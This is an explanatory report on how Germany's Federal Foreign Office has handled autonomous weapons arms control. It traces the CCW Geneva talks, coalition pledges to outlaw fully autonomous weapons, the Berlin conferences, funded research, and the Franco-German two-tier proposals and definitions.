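# The German Federal Foreign Office on arms control for AI and autonomous weapons

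## The ministry, the Geneva talks and the legal choices

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. States disagree about the definition, including whether it should cover defensive systems that armies already have. Since 2014, governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Germany's foreign ministry, the Federal Foreign Office (Auswärtiges Amt), represents the country there. German governments have promised to work for the "Ächtung" (outlawing) of fully autonomous weapons. The word could refer to a ban by treaty or only to a political norm against them.

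International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict. It obliges forces to distinguish civilians from military targets, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain, and to take precautions before they strike. Human control is the human judgement and ability to intervene that a state requires over a weapon's use of force. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the Geneva talks from 2024, told a UN meeting in 2025 that everybody seemed to agree on some human involvement. The difficulty, he said in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, is where to draw the line. He said an operator taking the device out of its box before use would "probably not" count as human intervention, but he had no agreed wording to offer for what would count.

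### Who handles the subject in Berlin and Geneva

For years, until 2026, the Foreign Office's department for International Order, the United Nations and Arms Control (OR) was responsible for arms control. In November 2025 the ministry's two state secretaries, von Geyr and Kotsch (2025), wrote to all staff that a new security policy department would take over arms control and disarmament, along with arms export control and cyber policy. They described the reorganisation as probably the ministry's largest in decades and linked it to an eight per cent cut in posts. In March 2026 the foreign minister, Wadephul (2026), listed eleven departments and their heads, to start work that summer. Dominik Mutter was appointed head of the security policy department, with the title of Political Director.

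Arms control has moved away from the UN desks and is now grouped with those for NATO and defence. This could be a promotion, since the subject now falls under the Political Director, or a sign that it has become one branch of security policy among several. The two letters do not make clear which it is, and neither mentions autonomous weapons.

No unit in the Auswärtiges Amt's organisation plan of 21 August 2026 has autonomous weapons in its title. The CCW most likely belongs to the section for humanitarian arms control, the usual label for treaties that restrict weapons because of the suffering they cause. That section is part of SR32, the conventional arms control unit in the directorate for arms control, non-proliferation and the OSCE (the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe) (SR-V-3). Unit SR13 handles cyber policy and the security aspects of new technologies, and the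 legal department has a unit for IHL.

The position of the Federal Government Commissioner for Disarmament and Arms Control is less clear. The office dates from 1965, when the government wanted to link its reunification efforts closely to the major powers' disarmament negotiations, according to the World Health Summit's biographical note on Susanne Baumann, one of the office's holders. In July 2026, the government told the opposition party AfD that the head of department OR had also held the post in recent years (Bundestag, *Bilanz des ersten Jahres der Tätigkeit der Beauftragten der Bundesregierung*, 2026). It said the Commissioner acted in agreement with the other ministries, represented Germany in international arms control bodies, met other governments, briefed the parliamentary subcommittee on disarmament and helped with the government's annual arms control report.

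The Commissioner's office was small. On 1 January 2026 it had two staff posts, neither in the senior grade of the civil service, and staff costs of 183,304 euros, according to the Bundestag's *Personelle und finanzielle Ausstattung von Bundesbeauftragten sowie Beauftragten und Koordinatorinnen und Koordinatoren* (2026). Any influence the Commissioner had probably came from running a department, which no longer exists.

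It is unclear whether the post survived the reform. The cabinet abolished a long list of commissioner posts in May 2025, but not this one (Bundesregierung, 2025). In its July 2026 reply, the government mostly described the Commissioner's work in the past tense, but in one answer it called her part of the ministry's structure. The title is missing from the August plan. This is some evidence that the post no longer exists, because the plan includes boxes whose abbreviations appear to match the commissioners for human rights and for religious freedom.

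Germany has a permanent mission in Geneva to the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum for arms control negotiations. The CCW is a separate body with its own members, but the same diplomats often work in both. Michael Biontino, who chaired the talks on autonomous weapons in 2015 and 2016, was Germany's ambassador to the Conference, and in den Bosch holds the equivalent Dutch post.

The Federal Ministry of Defence (BMVg) is responsible for military strategy and the purchase of weapons. Its top-level organisation chart also includes arms control, alongside armaments policy and security policy for the Euro-Atlantic area, so the Foreign Office is not the only ministry that deals with arms control. A subordinate agency, the Federal Office of Bundeswehr Equipment, Information Technology and In-Service Support (BAAINBw), handles contracts. The chart of BAAINBw (2025) has separate divisions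 for combat, air, sea and information technology. A foreign minister can therefore promise to outlaw a class of weapon but has no say over the procurement office, and the promise becomes government policy only if the defence ministry agrees.

### How the CCW works

The CCW consists of a framework convention, which holds the general provisions, and so far five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. Protocol III, for instance, restricts incendiary weapons, and Protocol IV bans lasers designed to blind. A state that joins the convention must accept at least two protocols but may decline the others. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore bind only the states that accepted it.

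The parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that a text passes only if nobody objects. A government can therefore block even a protocol that it would never have had to join. It may want to, because others will judge its conduct by the standard the protocol creates, whether or not it joins.

The usual argument for negotiating under such a rule is membership. The convention has 128 parties, and in den Bosch stressed that they include all the major military powers, unlike the members of some other weapons treaties. He would rather take longer over a text that everybody supports than settle for a quick one with little support among militarily significant states. The argument is reasonable, but a government with no interest in any outcome can also use it to delay the talks. Meanwhile, the technology has advanced, and in den Bosch himself observed that what was a future concern when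 the talks began is now a current one.

### Biontino's chairmanship, 2015–2016

The CCW parties took up the subject in 2013, when they asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The meetings had no power to negotiate a treaty. Biontino chaired the last two.

He consulted widely before the 2015 meeting, according to Angela Kane, a former UN head of disarmament affairs, in the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Kane thought the meeting was clearly productive. Some states called for a pre-emptive ban, and others wanted to keep a prohibition under consideration. No state said it was actively pursuing fully autonomous weapons. Only Israel and the United States expressly said they were keeping the option open, while Canada, France, Japan and the United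 Kingdom said they had no plans ever to acquire them. Such assurances were easy to give in 2015, when nobody had the weapons. Delegations spent much of the week discussing the advantages the weapons might bring.

The parties had given the 2016 meeting, held from 11 to 15 April, two tasks. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the chair was to submit a report "in his personal capacity" to the Fifth Review Conference that December, and the meeting could agree on recommendations by consensus. (Review Conferences take place about every five years and can set new mandates.) Biontino's report needed no government's approval and committed none, including Germany's, so it can't be taken as a statement of German policy.

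More than three-quarters of the 123 states that were then parties attended, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban. The fifth thematic session dealt with security, and a concluding session covered the summary report and the recommendations. The week brought little progress on substance. Just Security (2016) pointed out that the open issues were the same four an observer had identified after the first meeting in 2014: definitions, human control, accountability and weapons review, which is a state's legal check on a new weapon.

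On procedure, however, the meeting adopted recommendations for the first time, and did so unanimously. States proposed that the Review Conference set up an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, explains that "open-ended" refers to membership: any CCW party may take part, and other states and international organisations may attend. Acheson (2016), in *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*, welcomed the step but was dissatisfied with its terms. The recommendation left open how long the group would meet in 2017 and whether it would continue into 2018. The group's task was only to explore options and agree on possible recommendations about them, not to draft a treaty.

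Biontino's report on the meeting is dated 10 June 2016. He presented it to the Review Conference's preparatory committee on 1 September, starting from the premise that fully autonomous weapon systems did not yet exist. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows UN meetings, reported widespread support in the committee for setting up the GGE. In December the Review Conference agreed to establish the group and allotted it ten days of meetings in 2017, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called its most significant development of the year.

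It is difficult to say how much of this was Biontino's doing. States made the proposal, and an able chair mainly keeps anyone from objecting. The chairmanship is good evidence that Germany wanted the talks to continue on a formal footing, but it shows little about which rules Germany wanted them to produce.

### The expert group from 2017 to 2026

The GGE first met from 13 to 17 November 2017, for five of the ten days planned. It concluded that IHL applies fully to all weapon systems, including autonomous ones. In 2018 it drew up a set of guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons and that states should assess risks when they design and test them. In 2019 it added a principle on human-machine interaction, and the CCW parties endorsed the whole set. The principles are not law, but they remain a common reference because every party accepted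 them.

The consensus rule then began to block agreement. According to Digital Watch, the group finished its 2020 round in April 2021 without a substantive report, and later in 2021 it again failed to agree on conclusions. The Sixth Review Conference in December 2021 allowed the work to continue. The group's 2022 report was brief and mostly restated existing law. In its 2023 report, the group went somewhat further, saying that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law.

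At the end of 2023 the parties agreed on the group's first three-year mandate. The experts were to draft the building blocks of a possible instrument by consensus and "without prejudging its nature". They were to finish preferably before the end of 2025 and report to the Seventh Review Conference in late 2026. Under this mandate, in den Bosch wrote the rolling text, a draft he revised after each session. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross meanwhile called for a legally binding instrument, which, in den Bosch noted, went beyond the mandate. The Review Conference of November 2026 gave the experts until 2028 and again left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

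### Legal forms, and two questions that are easy to confuse

Four outcomes have figured most in the debate.

| Form | Who must agree on the text | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | The governments that issue it, or all CCW parties if they adopt it there | Nobody in law |
| Code of conduct | As for a declaration, usually with more detailed rules for practice | Nobody in law |
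| CCW protocol | All CCW parties, by consensus | The parties that accept the protocol |
| Treaty outside the CCW | The states that negotiate it, under voting rules of their choice | The states that join |

The treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions came about in the last of these ways. Like-minded governments left the consensus forum and wrote strict bans, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out. A political declaration is quicker, and large military powers may sign it, but a government that breaks it risks only its reputation. Some delegations have wanted none of the four options because they consider existing IHL sufficient. Others suggested a technical compilation of existing law and good practice. The options can be combined, and a declaration could be a step towards a treaty or a substitute for one.

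The form of an instrument determines whether it is legally binding, but not whether it prohibits a weapon or regulates it. A prohibition bars states from having the weapon at all, while regulation lets them have it subject to conditions. Either can be binding or non-binding. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers is a binding prohibition, and its protocol on incendiary weapons is binding regulation, since it limits how forces may use them but leaves the weapons themselves legal. Governments could also renounce fully autonomous weapons in a declaration, which would be a non-binding prohibition, or adopt a code of conduct on testing and operator training, which would be non-binding regulation.

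Even the delegations in Geneva have mixed up the content of the rules with their legal force. The list of proposals before the GGE in 2022 included both "legally binding instruments" and an option to prohibit and regulate on the basis of IHL, as though a state had to choose between them. Under the 2023 mandate, the experts deliberately separated the two questions and worked on prohibitions and regulations, leaving open whether these would be legally binding.

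German statements often address either the content of a rule or its legal form, but not both. A minister who calls for Ächtung addresses only the content, as does a negotiator who backs the two-tier approach, under which states prohibit one class of autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. A government that asks for a political declaration has chosen a form but may still be vague about what it would give up. A prohibition, binding or not, applies only to the weapons its definition covers. If the definition covers only machines that no army wants, a state can support the ban without changing its plans.

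## Promises, Berlin conferences and ministry-funded research

German parties form a government by signing a coalition agreement, which sets out their programme and is politically but not legally binding. In questions answered in the Bundesregierung's *Regulierung von Autonomen Waffensystemen* (2018), Green members of parliament recalled that the governing parties had promised the Ächtung of autonomous weapons in 2013 and again in 2018. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation close to the conservative CDU, described the relevant passages in three successive agreements as brief, sometimes a single sentence.

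### What "completely" does to the promise

The CDU, its Bavarian sister party the CSU and the social democratic SPD governed together from 2018 under a coalition agreement that the SPD published as *Koalitionsvertrag 2018 2021*. In 2021 the SPD, the Greens and the liberal FDP included a reworded version of the promise in their own agreement, *Koalitionsvertrag 2021 2025*.

| | 2018: CDU, CSU and SPD | 2021: SPD, Greens and FDP |
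|---|---|---|
| Weapons they reject | "Autonome Waffensysteme, die der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen sind" (autonomous weapon systems removed from human control) | "Letale Autonome Waffensysteme, die vollständig der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen sind" (lethal autonomous weapon systems completely removed from human control) |
| What they promise | They want to outlaw them worldwide | They are actively pushing for their international outlawing |

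Even in 2018 the parties rejected only those autonomous weapons that were outside human "Verfügung" (command). A soldier might, for example, launch a drone towards an area where it searches for vehicles and attacks them without further human approval. Under the 2018 wording, a critic could argue that the soldier no longer commands the attack and that the coalition had therefore rejected the drone. The word "vollständig" (completely) in the 2021 promise makes that argument much harder, because the soldier chose the area and the moment of launch. Read strictly, the 2021 promise covers only weapons over which people have no say at all.

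The addition of "lethal" probably matters less. It is the usual term in Geneva, although a government could use it to exclude weapons aimed only at equipment. The 2021 coalition also promised to actively pursue a ban, where the earlier wording only expressed a wish for one, but the ban it promised was narrower.

Neither coalition said what form the Ächtung (outlawing) should take. In 2018 the parties used the same verb, "ächten", when they wanted states to outlaw the use of explosive weapons in densely populated areas. In 2021 the new coalition supported a political declaration on the matter. A German coalition's call for outlawing can therefore end in a text without legal force.

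Before the 2021 coalition agreement included the restriction to complete loss of control, officials were already applying it to the broader sentence of 2018. In July 2018 the Foreign Office, replying to the Greens on the government's behalf, confined its answers to conceivable future weapons that were "gänzlich" (entirely) outside human decisions over life and death. It excluded weapons with autonomous sub-functions, such as systems for clearing mines or protecting troops.

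That limit leaves a lot of room. The Greens asked whether France's plan to invest 100 million euros a year in AI for weapons was consistent with the joint position it had taken with Germany in Geneva. The German government saw no conflict, since France opposed developing LAWS but could still research AI for weapons with autonomous functions. In another answer, the government rejected systems that remove the decision to use weapons "gegen Personen" (against persons) from human control. Taken literally, this would not cover an attack on an unmanned radar station.

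The government also admitted to parliament that the Geneva talks were falling short of its aim and that Ächtung did not seem achievable for the time being because the parties' positions were too far apart. It planned to seek first a mandate to negotiate a political declaration on effective human control, and then agreement on transparency measures and a military code of conduct. It planned no German law against autonomous weapons because, it said, IHL and arms control treaties already bound Germany. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, by contrast, argued for national rules and cited the coalition agreements as a reason.

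A national ban was the only form of Ächtung that Germany could have adopted without other states' consent. By ruling it out, the government made its promise depend on states that it already knew were opposed. The decision had some merit, since a German law would not restrain any other army.

### The March 2019 conference

In September 2018, two months after the Foreign Office had told parliament that a ban was out of reach for now, Heiko Maas, the SPD foreign minister from 2018 to 2021, called on states "to ban fully autonomous weapons – before it is too late". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) quoted him when it urged the German government to help launch treaty negotiations. Maas's party colleagues in parliament, the SPD-Fraktion (2019), also wanted the ban taken further. They strictly rejected "offensive" military force without human judgement, though the word "offensive" leaves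 room for defensive systems.

On 15 March 2019, ten days before the GGE's next session, Maas opened a conference in Berlin called "2019. Capturing Technology. Rethinking Arms Control". Its purpose was discussion. According to the conference material that ICT4Peace quoted, new weapons might call existing arms control arrangements into question, and participants were to consider how to adapt them. There were four thematic sessions, each with a research institute as partner, as SIPRI listed them:

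- lethal autonomous weapons, with the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) in Berlin
- missile technologies, with the Foundation for Strategic Research in Paris
- cyber instruments, with the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London
- biotechnologies, with SIPRI itself, which used the occasion to launch a report called *Bio Plus X*

Maas (2019), in *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas at the conference*, based his argument on the example of Fritz Haber, the German chemist whose work led to artificial fertiliser and who then helped the army use poison gas in the First World War. States prohibited such gas only in 1925, after it had killed tens of thousands of soldiers. Maas concluded that rules for weapons nearly always come too late. He opposed holding back technology itself, saying this would be fatal for an exporting country like Germany.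 He also argued that arms control is possible in tense times, since rivals had always used it to contain their rivalry. He then set out four proposals.

The first concerned autonomous weapons. Maas called killer robots an attack on human dignity and on the heart of the German constitution. He also warned that enemies could manipulate such weapons, and that they could miscalculate or set off "flash wars", in which automatic reactions escalate a conflict. Germany wanted to make effective human control over all lethal weapons an international principle, and so take "a major step towards" a global prohibition.

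The second was an international dialogue on missiles. Some missiles flew so fast that people barely had time to consider a response, and armed groups in the Middle East already had short-range ones. Maas thought the experts at the conference could form the core of the dialogue.

On cyberspace, his third subject, he suggested that countries start from interests they all share, such as protecting banks, trade and aviation from hackers, and develop universal norms of behaviour from them. He thought that the UN and the OSCE already offered the necessary forums and that only political will was missing. Finally, he promised to work for a permanent body of scientists under the 1975 Biological Weapons Convention to warn states about the misuse of biotechnology.

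Partan's *Germany Seeks Control for New Weapons* summarised the first proposal as a call for rules that would ban fully autonomous weapons and require human control over all lethal ones. Maas, however, had put the principle of control first, and he gave neither a date nor a legal form for the ban that was to follow. Euronews (2019) reported that he was pursuing a non-binding declaration instead of a ban because the United States, Russia and China were opposed. The ministry had described this plan to parliament the previous summer. It was defensible, but anyone who heard only the speeches would have expected Germany to be asking for a treaty.

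On the eve of the conference, Human Rights Watch (2019) called on Germany to open treaty negotiations with like-minded countries. A week later, activists from more than 100 organisations met in Berlin and rallied at the Brandenburg Gate with a life-sized robot.

### The three-nation declaration

At the conference Maas issued a political declaration with the Swedish and Dutch foreign ministers, Margot Wallström and Stef Blok. Jaura (2019), in *Germany Backs UN Chief in Countering Autonomous Weapons*, quoted it at length. The ministers pledged to work together to strengthen existing biological, chemical, conventional and nuclear arms control. They made five further points:

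- It was time to analyse the effects of new technologies and to identify where new rules were needed.
- States needed a shared understanding of how technology might change warfare.
- They should cooperate more closely against the uncontrolled spread of weapons.
- The development and use of all weapons had to comply fully with existing international law.
- Governments should talk more with science and industry and encourage ethical standards.

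These are commitments to study, talk and cooperate. None of the five points mentions autonomous weapons or includes a promise to give up any weapon, and the point on the law restates what already applied. The ministers' most specific demand was that Russia return to compliance with the INF Treaty, an agreement on intermediate-range missiles, before August. An agency report carried by Fox News led with that appeal and with the call for broader treaties that would include powers such as China. This was probably the main news of the day for many people outside Berlin.

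### What came of the four proposals

Maas actively pursued the first one. On 26 September 2019 he put autonomous weapons on the agenda of the Alliance for Multilateralism, an informal group of governments, when it met in New York with more than 50 foreign ministers present. They signed a declaration supporting the guiding principles that the GGE had drawn up. Human Rights Watch's *'Killer Robots:' Ban Treaty Is the Only Credible Solution* (2019) urged France, Germany and others to begin treaty negotiations instead.

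The CCW parties adopted the principles on 15 November. In the German Federal Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles* (2019), Maas called this a big step towards a worldwide ban but conceded that Germany was still far from its objective. The ministry called the principles the first "politically binding" rules on the subject and said many of them came from proposals Germany had made with France. The statement's headline described them as principles for "the use of fully autonomous weapons systems", although Maas said in the same statement that killer robots must never become a reality. The parties had also agreed to draft a normative framework by the 2021 Review Conference, but the experts failed to do so.

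The other three proposals had mixed results. The Missile Dialogue Initiative began in 2019 and became a forum for officials and experts, but the INF Treaty still collapsed. On cyberspace, Maas had proposed norms that every country would accept. He later pointed to an EU sanctions regime against attackers, which does punish breaches of norms, but only on the EU's own authority. Six years after Germany proposed a scientific body on biological weapons, the German government (Bundesregierung) was still working to have it created, according to its annual disarmament report, *Rüstungskontrolle, Abrüstung, Nichtverbreitung 2025*. By then the body's planned remit included AI and nanotechnology.

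In its account of 2019, the German Federal Foreign Office listed the conference itself among the government's initiatives to strengthen arms control.

### The 2020 conference

The second conference took place on 6 November 2020, during the pandemic and while the US was still counting votes in its presidential election. Most participants joined online, and Maas spoke from quarantine at home. Graef and Kütt report in *International Conference of the German Federal Foreign Office* that more than 1,000 policymakers, diplomats, academics, soldiers and people from industry attended.

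Four workshops preceded the main event. Graef and Kütt, of the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, ran one on how new technology could help arms control. Their examples were commercial satellite images for checking treaty compliance, data analysis shared among many volunteers, and open-source software that all sides can inspect. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, and the ministry hosted a round table on how emerging technologies affect trust between states, according to the Secure World Foundation's *SWF Participates in Conference & Workshop on Capturing Technology and Rethinking Arms Control* (2020). The Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares reported in *Rethinking arms control* that autonomous weapons and drone swarms were on the programme alongside nuclear weapons. Participants in the preparatory workshop agreed that transparency and trust-building remained essential.

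Maas (2020), in *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas at the conference*, mentioned the fear of killer robots but did not repeat his call for a ban. He presented the guiding principles as a way to ensure human accountability for the use of autonomous weapons. He and his Czech, Dutch, Finnish and Swedish colleagues wanted the EU to play a stronger role, beginning with a "strategic process" on the responsible military use of new technologies. He set no deadline for the process and named no rule it should produce. One speech does not prove a change of policy, and the ban had been the declared goal only a year before. Still, the emphasis had moved from banning autonomous weapons to ensuring that armies would use them properly.

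### From Baerbock to Wadephul

Annalena Baerbock succeeded Maas in December 2021. Her party, the Greens, had pressed the government in 2018 on what it was doing to bring about the Ächtung (outlawing) of autonomous weapons. The new coalition agreement gave the Greens the Foreign Office and narrowed the promised Ächtung to weapons "completely" beyond human control. It also committed the coalition to early arms control initiatives on military uses of AI, biotechnology, hypersonic missiles, space and cyberspace. The coalition agreed to let the Bundeswehr arm its drones under binding conditions, which by its own definitions did not contradict its promise on autonomous weapons.

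In May 2025 Johann Wadephul, a Christian Democrat, became foreign minister under a new coalition agreement between the CDU, CSU and SPD, *Verantwortung für Deutschland* (2025). According to the government's disarmament report for that year, submitted to parliament in May 2026, the agreement puts defence capability and deterrence through NATO at the centre of security policy. The government describes arms control as a complement to both and pursues it where its goals can still be achieved. It sees no tension between arms control and the growth of the Bundeswehr, because both are supposed to serve the same security.

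The report's introduction calls military AI one of the most important challenges for arms control. The government wants to benefit from the technology, for instance in checking compliance with treaties, while containing its risks and ensuring that armed forces use it responsibly and only in accordance with international law. The introduction does not mention Ächtung, but the government may still hold that goal, since an introduction sets priorities and the report covers the CCW in a separate chapter. The introduction does suggest that Germany now discusses the subject under the general heading of responsible use, the phrase Maas chose in 2020.

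### The research the ministry paid for

In 2018 the Greens asked what concrete steps the government had taken towards Ächtung. The government's answer included research funding for the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of experts led by SWP, the Berlin institute that ran the session on autonomous weapons at the 2019 conference. The panel presented its findings on the margins of GGE sessions, so delegates heard them during the negotiations.

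iPRAW divided human control into two parts. Control "by design" concerns what engineers build into a weapon so that people can understand it and intervene. Control "in use" concerns what commanders and operators do with it in a particular operation. On this account the drone in the earlier example raises several practical questions, such as what the soldier knows about the target area and whether anyone can call off the attack. The test in the 2021 coalition agreement asks only whether control has disappeared completely.

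The government accepted part of this approach, telling the Greens that agreement on minimum standards of effective human control was central to the Geneva talks. But its definition of LAWS was narrower than that of Dahlmann and Dickow (2019), whose study for SWP counted any weapon that needs no human intervention to select and engage a target. Their definition covers the drone from the moment it searches for vehicles on its own, whereas the government's 2018 wording would probably leave it out. That the ministry was paying an institute whose researchers disagreed with its definition suggests that the research was independent. It also means that the government knew of a broader definition when it kept to the narrow one. Funding a panel is evidence of interest in an idea, but it does not show that German negotiators argued for the idea or that the defence ministry applied it.

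The ministry's largest documented commitment was to a project on arms control and emerging technologies at IFSH in Hamburg. The project was launched in May 2019 under the physicist Götz Neuneck, and Niels Annen, a minister of state at the Foreign Office, spoke at the opening. VCDNP's *Arms Control and Emerging Technologies* (2019), a notice from a Vienna disarmament centre, described it as a "multi-year, multi-million euro project" funded by the ministry. The project covered new security risks in general and how arms control could contain them, so only part of the money can have gone towards work on autonomous weapons.

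The ministry also funded doctoral students at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF). According to PRIF's *Engage in Dialogue* (2024), four students began in 2019, and each spent at least three months working at the Foreign Office. The first round ended in 2024, and two new students started in 2025. One of the first four, Anna-Katharina Ferl, studied autonomous weapons. She joined the unit then responsible for conventional arms control, helped Germany prepare for the Geneva talks and helped organise one of the "Rethinking Arms Control" conferences. She later held a workshop for the ministry on brain-computer interfaces, which could shorten the time between a soldier's decision and a machine's response.

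The placements gave the researchers an unusually close view of how Germany forms its positions. Sascha Hach watched officials compile the spreadsheet of voting instructions for the UN, which he called "the software for Germany's voting behavior". How much the researchers influenced the ministry is less clear. All four valued the exchange but at times wished for more opportunities to contribute new approaches. PRIF described the ministry as stuck in its "operational mode", with files to process and meetings to prepare.

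## The proposals Germany put on paper in Geneva

Germany made its main proposals of 2017, 2021 and 2022 jointly with France. In April 2018 France was one of five states that explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new international law on fully autonomous weapons, along with Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018). Any joint paper had to be acceptable to France, which probably explains some of what Germany left out.

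### The 2017 paper: a declaration first

France and Germany submitted one of the ten working papers listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. They recommended a political declaration in which states would affirm that humans should continue to make the ultimate decisions on lethal force and keep sufficient control over their weapons. A code of conduct could follow the declaration, and a committee of technical experts would keep the diplomats informed about the technology.

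The two governments chose this order partly because Berlin saw no chance of consensus on a ban. According to ECFR's *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, some reluctant countries also feared that a ban would hamper their research on other kinds of AI, since the same technology has civilian and military uses. France and Germany later included a passage on access to such technology in the preamble they proposed.

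According to *Crunch Time* (2019) by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, the GGE had two concrete proposals before it by August 2018, the Franco-German plan and a proposal from Austria, Brazil and Chile to negotiate a legally binding instrument. The European Leadership Network's *Challenges of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* placed France and Germany between Austria, which wanted a ban, and the United Kingdom, which opposed any form of regulation.

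### Soft law with the military powers, or a treaty without them

The case for the Franco-German plan rests on the CCW's membership, which includes the major military powers. France (2024) argued that the CCW was the only forum where states could agree on measures that likely developers of LAWS would accept and carry out. The treaty on anti-personnel mines gives this argument some support. Russia never joined, and in 2025 five members on or near its border (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) gave notice that they were leaving. When war looks more likely, states can become less willing to keep a ban that a neighbour hasn't accepted.

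Soft law did not attract the military powers either. France and Germany had offered less than a treaty, but they still lacked the support of the United States, the most important state to win over. In 2017 it supported neither a political declaration nor a treaty, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4*.

In September 2026 the GGE adopted a set of elements for an instrument by consensus, which defenders of the German approach can cite as evidence that it worked. The United States, Russia and China did not block the text, but they gave up little. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia still saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted to leave the methods of human control to each state, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye had accepted the text as a "technical reference" and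 opposed using it as a basis for a treaty.

Soft law that includes the military powers is worth more than a treaty without them only if it contains specific commitments. The 2017 declaration would have affirmed a general principle, and the guiding principles of 2019 soon included much of the same content. Germany could also have joined a treaty with like-minded states while still seeking a declaration with everyone else, although it would then have accepted limits that Russia had not.

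### The definition of 2018

In April 2018 Germany described LAWS to the GGE as weapon systems that completely exclude the human factor from decisions about their employment. It also considered that a function or weapon must be able to learn and develop self-awareness to be called autonomous. It treated AI and autonomy as such separately, because it thought armed forces could use them lawfully.

Critics object that this definition covers no weapon anyone would build. No machine is known to be self-aware, and there is no agreed test for it. A commander would have little use for a weapon that might form its own view of the mission. The other half of the definition is nearly as restrictive. Read strictly, it requires the human factor to be completely absent, but somebody always decides to buy a weapon, load it and switch it on.

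The alternative is to look at what the machine does. *Artificial Intelligence in the Armed Forces* (2018) uses the test of whether a weapon selects and engages targets without human control. The paper was published by the Federal Academy for Security Policy, the German government's training institute in that field. By its test, some LAWS already exist, such as Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that circles over an area and attacks radar installations. Dahlmann and Dickow used much the same test. iPRAW, the expert panel the Foreign Office was funding, told the GGE that trying to separate automation from autonomy risked becoming a distraction and that the group should instead describe minimum requirements for human control.

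A narrow definition makes sense for deciding what to ban, because a broad one would include air defences that protect soldiers from incoming missiles, and no government with such systems would agree to the ban. But this doesn't justify the criterion of self-awareness, which has little to do with danger. A simple weapon that fires at anything warm and moving can kill civilians without learning anything. Germany seems to have come to a similar view, because its joint papers of 2021 and 2022 don't mention learning or self-awareness.

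### The two tiers

France and Germany were the only sponsors of the *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021). They proposed that the CCW parties commit not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use fully autonomous lethal weapons "operating completely outside human chain of command and control". Parties could have other lethal weapons with autonomous features under certain conditions. As in 2017, they again proposed a committee of technical experts, this time to monitor the technology and host voluntary exchanges on legal reviews.

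In August 2022, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) developed the outline into what they called a two-tier approach, without the committee. States should "outlaw" the fully autonomous weapons, the English word closest to the Ächtung in the coalition agreements, and regulate the rest. The conditions in the second tier follow a weapon through its life:

- During development, states test and certify the weapon for reliability and predictability and carry out a legal review.
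- Before a mission, people set the rules of engagement, the objective and the types of target, along with limits on area and duration that may vary with the situation.
- During use, people judge whether the attack meets the IHL rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution. They approve any substantial change to the mission and can deactivate the weapon.
- Afterwards, states review what the weapon did, investigate credible allegations of violations and prosecute those suspected of grave breaches.

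Commanders and operators also need training and must understand the weapon well enough to predict its behaviour and explain it later. States must take measures against safety and security risks. The 2021 outline had given examples such as protection against cyberattack and controls to keep the weapons out of the wrong hands.

The list is demanding, but it leaves many decisions to each army. The seven states set no maximum area or duration. They required communication links and a means of deactivation "unless technically not feasible", an exception that might well cover a munition flying through heavy jamming. They did not restrict attacks on people. They also left the legal form open, whereas France and Germany had expressly chosen a declaration in 2017.

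The first tier, which applies to weapons "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", has a different weakness. If "and" means that both must be missing, the tier does not cover a weapon that nobody can influence after launch, as long as a commander launched it within a chain of command. France later described the banned group as systems that act without any form of human subordination, which is hardly broader.

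### Would the ban add anything to existing law?

The seven states described LAWS that cannot comply with international law as already "de facto prohibited" and called fully autonomous LAWS unlawful. A sceptic can reasonably ask why anyone should negotiate a ban on weapons that are already illegal. Russia made a similar argument against any new rules in 2026.

One answer is that general law needs to be spelled out when technology changes. IHL forbids indiscriminate attacks, but each government decides for itself whether a new weapon can comply. Ireland told the GGE in September 2026 that the CCW exists because general principles need to be spelled out in this way. If states agree on a named category of weapons, a government has less room to interpret the law in favour of its own weapon.

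There is a stronger case that the second tier would add to existing law. The duty to review new weapons is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States and Türkiye have not joined. A binding instrument could extend that duty to them, although France and Germany had only wanted to encourage such states to accept it. No IHL treaty expressly requires a human to approve changes to a weapon's mission. The United States insisted in 2026 that control and human judgement are part of complying with IHL and should not become separate legal standards, which is some evidence that making them binding would change the law.

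The objection still applies to the first tier, because a ban on weapons that cannot comply with IHL affects a state only if it admits that its weapon cannot comply. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed two rules that are easier to check. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for a ban on LAWS that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of IHL violations, for instance against soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

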